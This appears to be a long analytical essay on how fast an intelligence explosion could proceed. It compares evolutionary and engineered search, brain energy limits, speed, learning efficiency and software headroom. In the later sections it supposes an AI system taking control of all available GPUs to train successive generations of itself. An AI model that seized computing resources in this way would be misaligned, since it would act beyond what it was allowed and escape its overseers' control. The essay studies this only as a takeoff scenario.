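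A cleverer method can't avoid most of this penalty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, study bowl-shaped functions whose steepness is limited. With gradients, a search needs about 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the lowest value. They prove that for moderate accuracy, any search that uses only the function's values needs about *n*/ε² steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, give the penalty as √*n* because they measure the error left after a given number of steps. That error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so making up a factor of √*n* takes *n* times as many steps.

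Populations can recover some of the lost time. *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026) notes that a search that tests *m* directions at once needs *m* times fewer rounds to reach the same accuracy. If a genome had three billion independent adjustable positions, a population of a million would reduce a billionfold penalty in trials to a few thousandfold in generations. The number of trials would stay the same, so a designer's advantage can be much larger in trials than in time.

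All these results assume one smooth valley, whereas real genomes and neural networks have much rougher landscapes. A designer also needs a formula that connects every adjustable number to the error. Nobody can calculate the slope of an animal's chance of survival with respect to a letter of its DNA. AI researchers can't calculate a slope for most of their decisions either, such as which kind of network to build or which data to collect. They make these choices by reasoning and experiment, so the factor of *n* applies only to adjusting an existing design.

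### Moravec's ten million

One of Kruel's readers replied with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machine minds are evolving about ten million times faster than natural ones did. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec compares the largest nervous systems of each geological period with the memory of common large computers, counting one neuron as one bit.

| Animals | Years ago | Neurons | Computers with about as many bits |
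|---|---|---|---|
| Early worms | 570 million | a few hundred | 1940 |
| First fish | 470 million | 100,000 | 1955 |
| Amphibians | 370 million | a few million | 1965 |
| Small mammals | 220 million | several hundred million | 1985 |
| Early primates | about 65 million | several billion | 1995 |
| Apes | 30 million | 20 billion | 2000 |

The whole table covers 540 million years of animals and 60 years of computers, a ratio of nine million. The ratios for single intervals range from about 7 million to 16 million, so the estimate does not depend on one pair of dates. It also doesn't depend on how neurons are matched to bits, because counting each neuron as a thousand bits would make every computer date later but leave the rate of growth much the same.

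The obvious objection is that engineers copy what evolution has already produced. Moravec agrees that the second journey is easier because "we have a guide" in the history of animals, and *The Universal Robot* (1991) had already compared this to peeking at the "back of the book". The objection applies well to robots that imitate animal senses and movement, but less to the figures in the table, since the engineers who made larger computer memories learned very little from brains.

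The bigger problem is the starting date, because engineers in 1940 already had mathematics, electricity and factories. If we count from the invention of writing, about 5,000 years ago, the advantage falls to a factor of roughly 100,000. If we count from the appearance of our species, roughly 300,000 years ago, it falls to about 2,000. The right starting date depends on what we want to predict. AI systems that do research would start with everything people already know, so the higher figure, counted from 1940, fits their situation better.

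We can also infer little about intelligence from Moravec's measure. Animals may have kept small brains because large ones need a lot of food, in which case evolution was not searching for a way to build larger ones during much of the 540 million years. Memory is also only one part of a mind. Moravec expected that broadly competent robots with the computing power of a lizard might exist by 2010. Computers had passed that power by then, but the robots had not appeared. His figure of ten million is a fair estimate of how much faster hardware grew, but applying it to the design of minds would be risky.

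### A training run against the evolution anchor

A second estimate compares amounts of computation. Cotra put the computation done by all animal nervous systems at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Among the training runs for which the research institute Epoch AI had published estimates by September 2025, the largest used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ratio is 2 × 10¹⁴, or about 14 orders of magnitude. Later runs are probably larger, but a run a hundred times as large would still leave a ratio of 2 × 10¹².

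The result depends heavily on what each side of the division includes:

| What is counted | Natural selection | Designers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's anchor and one training run | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom's neurons and one training run | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cotra's anchor and all human thought | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁵ | 10⁶ |

The last row accounts for what AI systems learn from human writing. Evolution produced minds without any examples of intelligent thought, while a language model starts with trillions of words written by people. One way to include this help is to count all the thinking people have ever done as part of the designers' computation. About 10¹¹ people have lived, for about 10⁹ seconds each. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they performed 10³⁵ FLOP altogether. This greatly overstates the help, since most thought was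 never written down, but the designers' advantage is still a factor of a million.

Counting only the final run also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that taught researchers how to do it. If these used a hundred times as much computation as the final run, the advantage would be about a hundred times smaller.

The two searches also produced different things, which is harder to correct for. Current AI systems do better than most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but much worse at tasks such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. They also learn less efficiently than people do. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, which is 500 times less than the training run. Natural selection produced an efficient learner that can also control a body, and designers have not yet matched it. The 14 orders of magnitude would be the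 true search advantage only if both searches had reached the same result, so the figure is best treated as optimistic.

### Wings, wheels and leaves

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel judged the advantage by comparing finished products, arguing that artificial flight has never greatly surpassed natural flight. The energy figures partly support this. A Boeing 747 burns about 12 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, at 43 megajoules per kilogram. If the plane weighs 300 tonnes, it uses 1.7 kilojoules to move each kilogram one kilometre. This figure, like the others in the table, is approximate.

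| Measure | Nature | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to fly 1 kg for 1 km | pigeon: 4 kJ; gliding albatross: 0.6 kJ | Boeing 747: 1.7 kJ |
| Energy to move 1 kg for 1 km by human muscle | walking: 3 kJ | cycling: 0.6 kJ |
| Share of sunlight captured | crop plant: 1% | solar panel: 20% |

The airliner is more energy-efficient than the pigeon but less efficient than the albatross, although it flies at 900 kilometres per hour and gets no help from the wind. The bicycle allows a more direct comparison because the same muscles supply the power with or without it. Wheels, which natural selection never produced at this size, cut the energy needed by a factor of five where there is a road.

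Plants store energy as sugar, while solar panels produce electricity that still has to be stored. Turning that electricity into hydrogen and allowing for other losses reduces the panel's lead to about tenfold. This comparison also leaves out that plants build and repair themselves, and that natural selection never favoured them for the energy they would yield to people.

In these examples, the better design outperforms the other by a factor of between 2 and 20, and sometimes the better design is nature's. These factors compare the quality of the designs, not how long it took to find them. Birds have been flying for about 150 million years, and people have been building powered aircraft for a little over 120. If the results are roughly equal, designers were about a million times faster. Kruel's comparison is therefore compatible with a large advantage in search speed, but it is a reason not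 to assume that a fast search ends at a much better design.

Kruel also compared lifting power. By his figures, a harpy eagle can carry over 75% of what it weighs, whereas the biggest 747 freighter can take off weighing nearly twice as much as it does when empty. A reader replied that small things are relatively stronger because of physics, not better design. If an object becomes *L* times as long and keeps its shape, its strength grows with the cross-section of its parts, as *L*², while its weight grows as *L*³, so its strength relative to its weight falls as 1/*L*. If an ant that can lift twenty times its weight were a thousand times as long, it would have only about 2% of the strength it needs to hold itself up.

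The same rule applies to the eagle. A loaded 747 weighs about 50,000 times as much as a harpy eagle. An eagle scaled up to that weight would be about 37 times as long and have about 5% of the strength it needs to lift its own body. The aircraft lifts itself and almost as much again in fuel and cargo. So the scaling reply is right, and Kruel's lifting figures favour the engineers once we allow for size. His point about manoeuvrability is stronger, since an eagle can seize prey on a mountain slope and no airliner can do anything similar.

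Kruel's dragonfly is a better example for his side. He argued that even if we were given the design of an artificial dragonfly that was perfect except for its flight, we couldn't make it outfly real ones. The scaling law can't explain that difference, because both dragonflies are the same size. Small motors are less efficient than large ones, and a small battery holds little energy, while insects use muscles and fuel that work well at that size. Engineers' lead is largest when they can choose the size, materials and conditions, and may disappear when they have to match an organism's specifications exactly.

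His last case is altruism, which benefits groups and not only individuals. Kruel thought it showed an ingenuity that people have not equalled. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton had explained much of it in 1964, however, without any ingenuity. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives spreads if

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and *r* is the share of genes they have in common through descent. With full siblings *r* is one half, so the help pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Helping can begin with small acts and increase gradually, and each step favours the gene. This is the kind of problem that natural selection handles well. The case also gives no time or number of trials for either side, so no search advantage follows from it.

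### Is engineering ever harder than evolution?

Yudkowsky claims more generally that engineering something is no harder than evolving it. An engineer can do whatever natural selection does, including changing a design at random and keeping the improvements. An engineer can also think ahead, copy, and skip useless intermediate designs. Each successive improvement should therefore take engineers no more search than it took natural selection. If the claim is right, a step that evolution managed quickly, such as the one from ape to human, can't be extremely hard for engineers.

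The claim is convincing in principle, but the bound may be too high to be useful. An engineer with no better idea would have to rerun the evolutionary search, which at 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much computation as the training run above. If the largest run grew fourfold every year, it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 24 years.

Repeating only the last stretch of human evolution would take less compute. Suppose 100,000 of our ancestors were alive in each 25-year generation over the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. That is 24 billion lives. If we allow 10²⁴ FLOP for each brain over its lifetime, the total is about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or roughly 50 million times the training run. The engineer would also need a working ape brain to start from and a simulated world to test it in.

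If a more efficient evolutionary search saved 25 orders of magnitude, the largest saving Shulman and Bostrom considered, Cotra's figure would fall to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an ordinary laptop could perform in a few hours. Researchers have run much larger evolutionary searches without producing anything like a mind, so either the saving is much smaller or nobody has found the right environment for the search.

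The bound can also fail because evolution and engineers face different tasks. Natural selection began each step with a working animal and tested every change in the real world. Engineers begin with computers and have to invent their own tests, which may reward the wrong thing. No workshop can make a dragonfly the way an egg grows into one, because machine parts don't assemble themselves as cells do. This difference matters less for minds than for bodies if a mind can run on ordinary computers.

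Designers can't always avoid a hard problem by copying evolution's solution. Kruel remarked that many people can't handle even the complexity of a worm's brain. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of one species of worm in 1986, and decades later they still could not fully reproduce its behaviour from the map. An engineer who wants to borrow from a brain has to work out which details matter, whereas natural selection improves designs without any understanding of them.

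The bound would also be higher if luck played a large part in evolution on Earth, making intelligence harder to evolve than Earth's history suggests. This concern applies mainly to the steps before mouse-like animals.

Finally, the bound covers only steps that natural selection has taken. It gives some assurance that engineers can reach human-level intelligence, since evolution did. But no animal has gone far beyond that level, so evolution gives us no upper limit on how hard the next step would be.

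## How far above the human brain a designed mind could go

No animal is far more intelligent than humans, so estimates of how far a designed mind could surpass the brain have to start from physics and neuroscience. Such a mind could use less energy for each step of thought, take those steps faster, learn more from the same amount of computation, or run better software. The energy limit is the easiest to calculate, although people disagree about how much of the gap between the brain and that limit designers could close.

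### The least energy that a bit can cost

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out a minimum price for erasing information. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it means putting it into one particular state, whatever it held before. The number of possible states falls from two to one, which lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy never decreases, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. As the physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), temperature sets the price of entropy in energy. At temperature *T*, a computer has to release at least this much heat for each bit:

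minimum energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

Body temperature is 310 kelvin, so the minimum energy to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits per second.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, estimates how much the brain does by counting the signals that arrive at synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

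In the upper part of that range, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, the brain would be using between 7 million and 70 million times the minimum energy if each event did the work of erasing one bit. But an event may do more. If it is equivalent to multiplying two eight-bit numbers, which contain 16 bits in total, the ratio falls to between 400,000 and 4 million. In a passage quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Yudkowsky puts the brain at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, which is near the low end of this range.

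Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, because most of what goes on in its cells is maintenance. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute expects the same in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, since a neuron needs complicated machinery to send one bit along its length. He accepts the division above only as a first rough bound, because Landauer's formula covers a single erasure, while the brain constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once.

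This large gap is weak evidence of what engineers could build. Wolpert estimates that silicon computers are seven or eight orders of magnitude short of the limit, and Riedel thinks getting a useful computer close to it is extraordinarily hard.

### Cannell's case against energy headroom

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the engineer Cannell argues that almost none of the gap is usable. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of practical limits, he explains, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching the brain, and an intelligence explosion might compress those decades into a much shorter time. But if the brain is already close to the limits, a machine that matches it will have used up most of the possible improvement.

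An electronvolt (eV) is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 eV. Cannell begins with reliability, calculating that a switch working at that energy gives the wrong result 49% of the time. At 0.1 eV it fails about 1% of the time, and ordinary electronics needs around 1 eV.

A synapse also does more than switch a bit. Cannell treats each synaptic event as a multiplication that the brain performs with a flow of charged particles. A flow of *N* particles varies randomly by about √*N*, so it can represent only about √*N* distinct levels. Eight-bit precision requires 256 levels and therefore about 65,000 particles. Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000, which he says is close to the number of ions that cross the membrane at a typical synapse. At 0.1 eV per particle, one event uses 10,000 eV.

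The brain's actual consumption, at 20 watts and 10¹⁴ events per second, is about 1.2 million eV per event. How wasteful that is depends on what one thinks the event requires:

| What a synaptic event requires | Minimum energy | Brain's consumption as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.02 eV | 70 million |
| Erasing two eight-bit numbers | 0.3 eV | 4 million |
| One reliable switch in ordinary electronics | 1 eV | 1 million |
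| An eight-bit multiplication with charged particles | 10,000 eV | 100 |

With 10¹⁵ events per second, every multiple in the last column would be ten times smaller.

Cannell's other argument concerns wiring, which fills most of the volume of both brains and chips. He divides a wire into segments about a nanometre long and assumes that passing a bit through each segment takes as much energy as switching the bit. This predicts that moving one bit one millimetre takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is about what real chips use. By the same rule, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. He concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size.

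### What the critics established

The LessWrong contributor DaemonicSigil (2023) replied to each point in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A reliable bit does need more energy to hold it in place, but a machine can recover most of this energy when it erases the bit, and physics requires it to lose only *kT* ln 2. A designer doesn't have to multiply with noisy flows of particles, and the minimum energy needed to multiply two eight-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 eV. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

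Cannell answered that the 0.32 eV figure was calculated without considering how real multipliers work. He has a point, because an ordinary digital multiplier erases many intermediate results as well as its inputs. Getting near 0.32 eV would require a circuit that undoes its own intermediate steps.

The wiring argument did worse. Cannell and two others funded a contest for the best technical arguments about his claims, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) names four winners, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and spxtr. Erdil had suggested testing Cannell's rule on a real cable, although he doubted that any cable would break it. spxtr did this calculation for 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. Given a one-watt signal, the cable turns about 0.9 watts into heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. It therefore uses roughly 0.06 femtojoules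 per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure.

Byrnes, a physicist, explained why the rule fails. A signal crosses a wire a tenth of a millimetre long in about a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), while the voltage at its end takes about a hundred times as long to change. The voltage therefore rises along the whole wire at the same time. Its segments never hold different bits, so no segment has to erase one value to take on the next, and Landauer's limit doesn't apply.

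A coaxial cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, and spxtr agreed that real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules for good engineering reasons. But unlike the laws of thermodynamics, those reasons can change with new materials and designs. The contest's organiser, who had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, ended up thinking that the model of wires was probably invalid.

In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Conventional computers erase information as they work. A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo each step, so it can avoid nearly all erasures, but Cannell doubts that anyone will make one practical in the foreseeable future. Wolpert is more sceptical, because the machine must clear everything it has stored before starting a new job, and he thinks this cancels the energy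 savings. Riedel disagrees, and his argument seems stronger. A reversible computer can copy out its answer and then run backwards, which clears the working memory without erasing it, so only the inputs and outputs require energy for erasure. He estimates that this makes the computation two or three times slower.

So physics allows a machine several orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, but no known way of building computers achieves that. Conventional hardware is still less efficient than the brain. By Cannell's comparison, a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI systems, used about 30 times as much energy in 2021 as a brain doing a similar amount of computation. It would be unwise to count on more than one or two orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency in the first years after machines match human researchers.

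### Speed

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second, and their fastest signals travel at about 100 metres per second. Computer chips run at around a billion cycles per second, and their signals travel at about half the speed of light. Chips are therefore about a million times faster on both measures. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds.

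Cannell argues that heat and memory would prevent a designed mind from running extremely fast. A machine built like a brain, and just as efficient, would need 10 watts at a thousand steps per second but 10 megawatts at a billion, which would make it hotter than the surface of the sun if it were inside a skull. Memory is a limit because a fast processor can reach only a small amount of data at full speed. In 2021 a single GPU could do arithmetic fast enough for a network the size of the brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Connecting a thousand GPUs to get enough memory would also provide enough arithmetic for a thousand copies, so such hardware is better suited to running many minds at moderate speed than one extremely fast mind.

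Both problems shrink if the machine can be bigger than a head. If engineers spread the same circuit over a hall ten metres across, a signal at half the speed of light would cross it in 67 nanoseconds, whereas the brain's fastest signals need a millisecond to cross ten centimetres. The machine could therefore think roughly 15,000 times as fast as a person, completing a year of thought in 35 minutes. Even if its wires, being a hundred times as long, used a hundred times as much energy, it would need about 15 megawatts, which a data centre can supply and cool. This assumes hardware as efficient as neurons, which nobody has built yet.

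Existing systems have a much smaller speed advantage. Cannell estimates that humans think at about ten tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one. Commercial language models usually write tens or hundreds of tokens per second. A tenfold speed advantage is more realistic for the near future than a millionfold one, although nothing in physics prevents the advantage from growing.

### A lifetime of learning

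The largest training run with a published estimate in September 2025 used about 500 times as much computation as a brain does in its first 30 years, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks that rate is more likely than not enough to match the brain. Language models also need far more examples. At ten tokens per second, a person processes about 10 billion tokens in 30 years, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed about 1,000 times as many.

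The same is true of games. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

This suggests that software could improve at least 500-fold, because the brain already learns that efficiently, but the ratio depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each synaptic event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. At the top of that range, a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the training run is only five times as large as a lifetime, compared with 50,000 times as large at the bottom.

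The genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits are far too few to list the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so what a child inherits must be mostly a layout and a set of learning rules. Those are software that a designer could hope to find. This weakens the objection that a child does not start from nothing because evolution has already done the work that the evolution anchor is meant to count.

Training a model and educating a person also produce different results. A training run produces a model with some knowledge of nearly every subject, which its owner can copy as many times as the hardware allows. Educating a million people takes a million lifetimes, or 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the training run. Counting each copy as a mind, training a model already takes less compute per mind, although the million people would each know different things.

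Part of the gap also comes from developers' choices. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell points out that developers can use the same amount of computation to train a brain-sized model on one lifetime's worth of data, or to train a model a hundred times smaller for much longer. They have preferred smaller models, which are cheaper to run. He thinks this is why GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, knew more facts than any person but was worse than an expert at working through an unfamiliar problem.

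### Limits that bind animals but not engineers

The human brain's efficiency is impressive partly because evolution worked under such tight constraints. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the journalist Douglas Fox describes the obstacles to greater animal intelligence. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and 65% in newborns. Gorillas and other great apes spend up to eight hours a day looking for food and get enough energy for only 20 to 40 billion neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes our ancestors reached 86 billion only because cooking gave them more calories from the same food. A bigger head would also have trouble fitting through the birth canal.

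Making a brain larger also creates problems. An elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's, and signals take over a hundred times as long to cross it. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling the width of a fibre doubles the energy it uses and adds only about 40% to the speed. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the space in larger brains.

Making neurons smaller doesn't work either. A neuron fires when tiny valves in its membrane open and let charged atoms through, and heat alone can open a valve at the wrong moment. A large neuron has so many valves that one opening by accident makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that nerve fibres become too noisy to work at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner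 ones would do so more than a hundred times a second. Features on computer chips are already about ten times smaller than this limit.

Most of these limits disappear for a designer. Twenty watts for a year is 175 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a month's food for one person in most rich countries. The size of a data centre isn't limited by childbirth, and its long-distance signals travel through glass fibres at two-thirds of the speed of light. Perhaps most importantly, engineers can start again, while evolution has to keep to a plan about 600 million years old.

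Laughlin doubts that intelligence has a hard ceiling but expects diminishing returns from putting more resources into brains. Machines face diminishing returns too, because extra processors need extra communication, whatever the processors are made of. This makes diminishing returns the more serious limit for machines.

### How much better the software could be

Carlsmith compares estimating how much computation human intelligence needs to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when you have seen only one bridge. You can count its bricks to find a number that is enough, but not the smallest number that would do. Similarly, the amount of computation the brain does is enough for human intelligence, but less might be enough too. Carlsmith finds the reasons for thinking that less would do, including redundancy among neurons and the limits on evolution, more convincing than the reasons for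 thinking that it takes more.

Cannell thinks there aren't many better designs left to find. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he argues that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years exploring the possible designs and reached similar solutions in distantly related animals, and that AI researchers then arrived at the same kind of solution, large neural networks. In his video game example, each new generation of consoles made better games possible, and programmers needed only a few years to use nearly all of a console's capacity, but even the cleverest programmer couldn't run a modern game on a 1970s Atari.

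Similar solutions in different animals are some evidence that a design is hard to improve on. The biologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all use the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell and navigation. But all these animals build their circuits from neurons, under the same pressure to save energy, so the similarity may only show what works best with neurons. Evolution was also still finding large improvements recently. A rodent brain would have to weigh about 45 kilograms to hold as many neurons as a 1.4-kilogram human brain, because primates evolved a way to add neurons without making most of them bigger. The Atari example concerns a fixed task on a tiny machine that thousands of people understood completely, whereas nobody understands intelligence that well.

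In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much further software efficiency could rise once AI systems can do AI research without people. They estimate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches effective limits.

The estimate uses the brain as a milestone and adds further gains beyond it. If the first AI systems able to do this research take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, matching the efficiency of a human lifetime of learning would be an improvement of 4 orders of magnitude. The low end of the range requires another 2 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, and the high end another 12.

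The estimate for improvements beyond the brain came from interviewing people about what improvements were possible and how large each might be, then having others review the answers. One reviewer pointed out that there might be more fundamental improvements that nobody had listed, so the estimate includes an allowance for those. In a later discussion, one of the two authors called that allowance "especially ungrounded" and accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's.

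The top of the range, 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, is hard to take literally because it implies that a laptop could do a lifetime of human learning in about a second. It is more plausible as a claim about very large training runs, where better software might have the same effect as vastly more computation without reducing the computation that small runs need by the same factor. The first few orders of magnitude are much better supported, because the brain itself achieves them.

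### A brain or a civilisation

All these comparisons are with one human brain. Salamon and Bostrom's definition of an intelligence explosion uses a far higher standard, the capabilities of humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky argues that human civilisation is the right comparison, but that it uses its brains inefficiently.

Some rough arithmetic supports him. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and hardly any of that goes into AI research. If 100,000 people each do this research for 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year, their work is equivalent to that of about 20,000 brains working nonstop. Researchers also have to learn for more than 20 years before they can begin, they can pass on what they know only by talking and writing, and most of it is lost when they die. A copied AI system has everything the original knew from the start.

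Pooling many minds is also a poor substitute for one better mind. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with the help of several strong young players. If civilisation gains so little from additional minds on problems like this, a single more able system might overtake it sooner than we would expect from the number of people.

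But the chess game also suggests that a million copies of one AI system might accomplish much less than a million times as much as one copy. They would coordinate better than 50,000 strangers, but they would tend to make the same mistakes. Civilisation also has strengths that a vote on chess moves doesn't test, such as specialists who know different things, and factories and laboratories where people find out whether an idea works. Civilisation's inefficiency makes it easier for machines to surpass, but nobody has measured how much easier.

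### Whether low energy headroom would prevent an explosion

If Cannell is right about conventional hardware, an AI system could not quickly design chips a million times better than the brain. The most direct objection, which a reader raised in a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, is that the system could use more energy instead. A one-gigawatt power station could run 50 million brains at 20 watts each, or 1.7 million machine minds if they needed 30 times as much energy. Because these minds never rest, they would do the work of about 8 million full-time researchers. Moving data between chips might increase their energy use another hundredfold, which would reduce the total to about 80,000 researchers, close to the whole field in the example above.

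Cannell's energy argument is much stronger against an explosion within hours or days. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, together able to perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a day. He thought training a human-level system would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and assumed that each further level would take about ten times as much. Starting from 10²⁶, even a system that controlled all of these GPUs would need about 12 days to train its first successor, four months for the second and more than three years for the third. There are far more chips now, which shortens every step, but with a fixed number of chips each generation would still take about ten times as long as the one before.

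Better software changes this calculation. If each generation found a way to train the next with a tenth of the computation, every step would take the same 12 days without more efficient chips. The energy limit doesn't affect whether such improvements exist. Cannell's case against an explosion therefore depends on his view that software has little room left to improve, and he calls his argument for that view "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

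## Discovering a new approach and improving a known one

Cannell expects little from better software because he thinks evolution and AI researchers have already found the right type of design. If he is wrong, the speed of progress depends on what kind of improvement is left to find. An incremental improvement refines a known approach, so the designer knows in which direction to search. A discovery is a new approach that nobody could have specified in advance. A designer might find incremental improvements a million times faster than natural selection does, but make discoveries only a little faster.

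### Kruel's argument from luck

Kruel argued for roughly this in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. He accepted that intelligence has advantages "within known conceptual bounds", but he thought that the most important discoveries are unknown unknowns. A designer can't aim at something nobody has thought of, so Kruel concluded that intelligence makes these discoveries by "dumb luck", just as evolution does. He also thought that any dramatic increase in intelligence would need such discoveries. If both claims are right, a designer has a large advantage over evolution only in improving known approaches, which wouldn't be enough for an explosion.

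He compared intelligence to a searchlight. An explosion would require each increase in intelligence to lengthen the beam by more than the distance to the next discovery grows, and he saw no reason to assume that it would. He suggested that the noisiness of the human brain may even help, because distraction takes people off the path that the evidence supports. He wrote that even Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had made his own possible.

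One reader replied that more innovations happen where there are more scientists, with more time and better connections to each other, and that AI could greatly increase all of these. Another pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without a goal, so a faster process of the same kind could continue from there. Both replies show that the chance of a lucky discovery depends on the number of attempts, though neither shows that discovery is more than luck. Kruel did not estimate how much a designer would gain by making more attempts.

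### Blind variation and its critics

A third reader noticed that Kruel's argument resembles a theory by the psychologist Donald Campbell. In 1960 Campbell proposed that creative thought works like natural selection: the mind produces many variations, tests them against some standard and keeps the few that pass. He called the variations "blind", meaning that a thinker can't know beforehand which idea will work, so being right doesn't make an idea more likely to occur. Some ideas can still be more likely than others for other reasons.

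People use shortcuts such as memory, reasoning and imitation. Campbell argued that somebody originally found each shortcut by blind trial, and that using it still involves trying out possibilities at some level, for instance in imagination.

The psychologist Dean Simonton later turned the idea into a formula. Let *p* be the initial probability that a person thinks of an idea, *u* its usefulness, and *v* how far the person already knows that it is useful, each between 0 and 1. Then:

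creativity of the idea = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

If an expert is 90% likely to think of a fully useful idea (*p* = 0.9) and *v* is also 0.9, the idea's creativity score is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If *p* and *v* are both 0.1, an equally useful idea scores 0.81. But foresight lowers the score by definition, so the formula can't be evidence that creative people lack foresight.

The evidence from actual creative work is mixed. Simonton studied Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica* and found that they did not get steadily closer to the final version, as Picasso tried ideas and then abandoned them. The psychologist Robert Weisberg, a critic of the theory, replied that the basic composition was already present in the first sketches. Both observations can be true, because Picasso could not foresee every detail but was not choosing at random among all possible paintings either.

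Simultaneous discoveries, such as natural selection by Darwin and Wallace, have also been read as evidence both for chance and for the role of earlier knowledge. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples stay untouched, 368 are reached for by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 were made twice and 51 three times, so the chance model fits quite well. This does not show that scientists search blindly, because the model assumes that every apple is already within everyone's reach, and earlier knowledge puts discoveries within reach.

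Price's tree also illustrates a limit on searching in parallel. Ten times as many people would take practically every apple, but that is only 58% more than before. A million copies of an AI system that all know the same things could reach this limit quickly, unless their discoveries make new ones possible.

### What more trials buy

More trials help most when the standard of success is fixed. If one design in a thousand is good enough, a million trials will produce about a thousand good designs. Simonton similarly reported that the number of successful works in a person's career is roughly proportional to the total number they produce. In an intelligence explosion, however, each new design has to beat the best one so far, so every success raises the standard.

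Suppose that each trial is an independent draw from the same pool of designs. The *k*-th draw is the best so far with probability 1/*k*, since each of the first *k* draws is equally likely to be the best. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of records in *n* trials, counting the first trial as a record:

expected records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln(*n*) + 0.58

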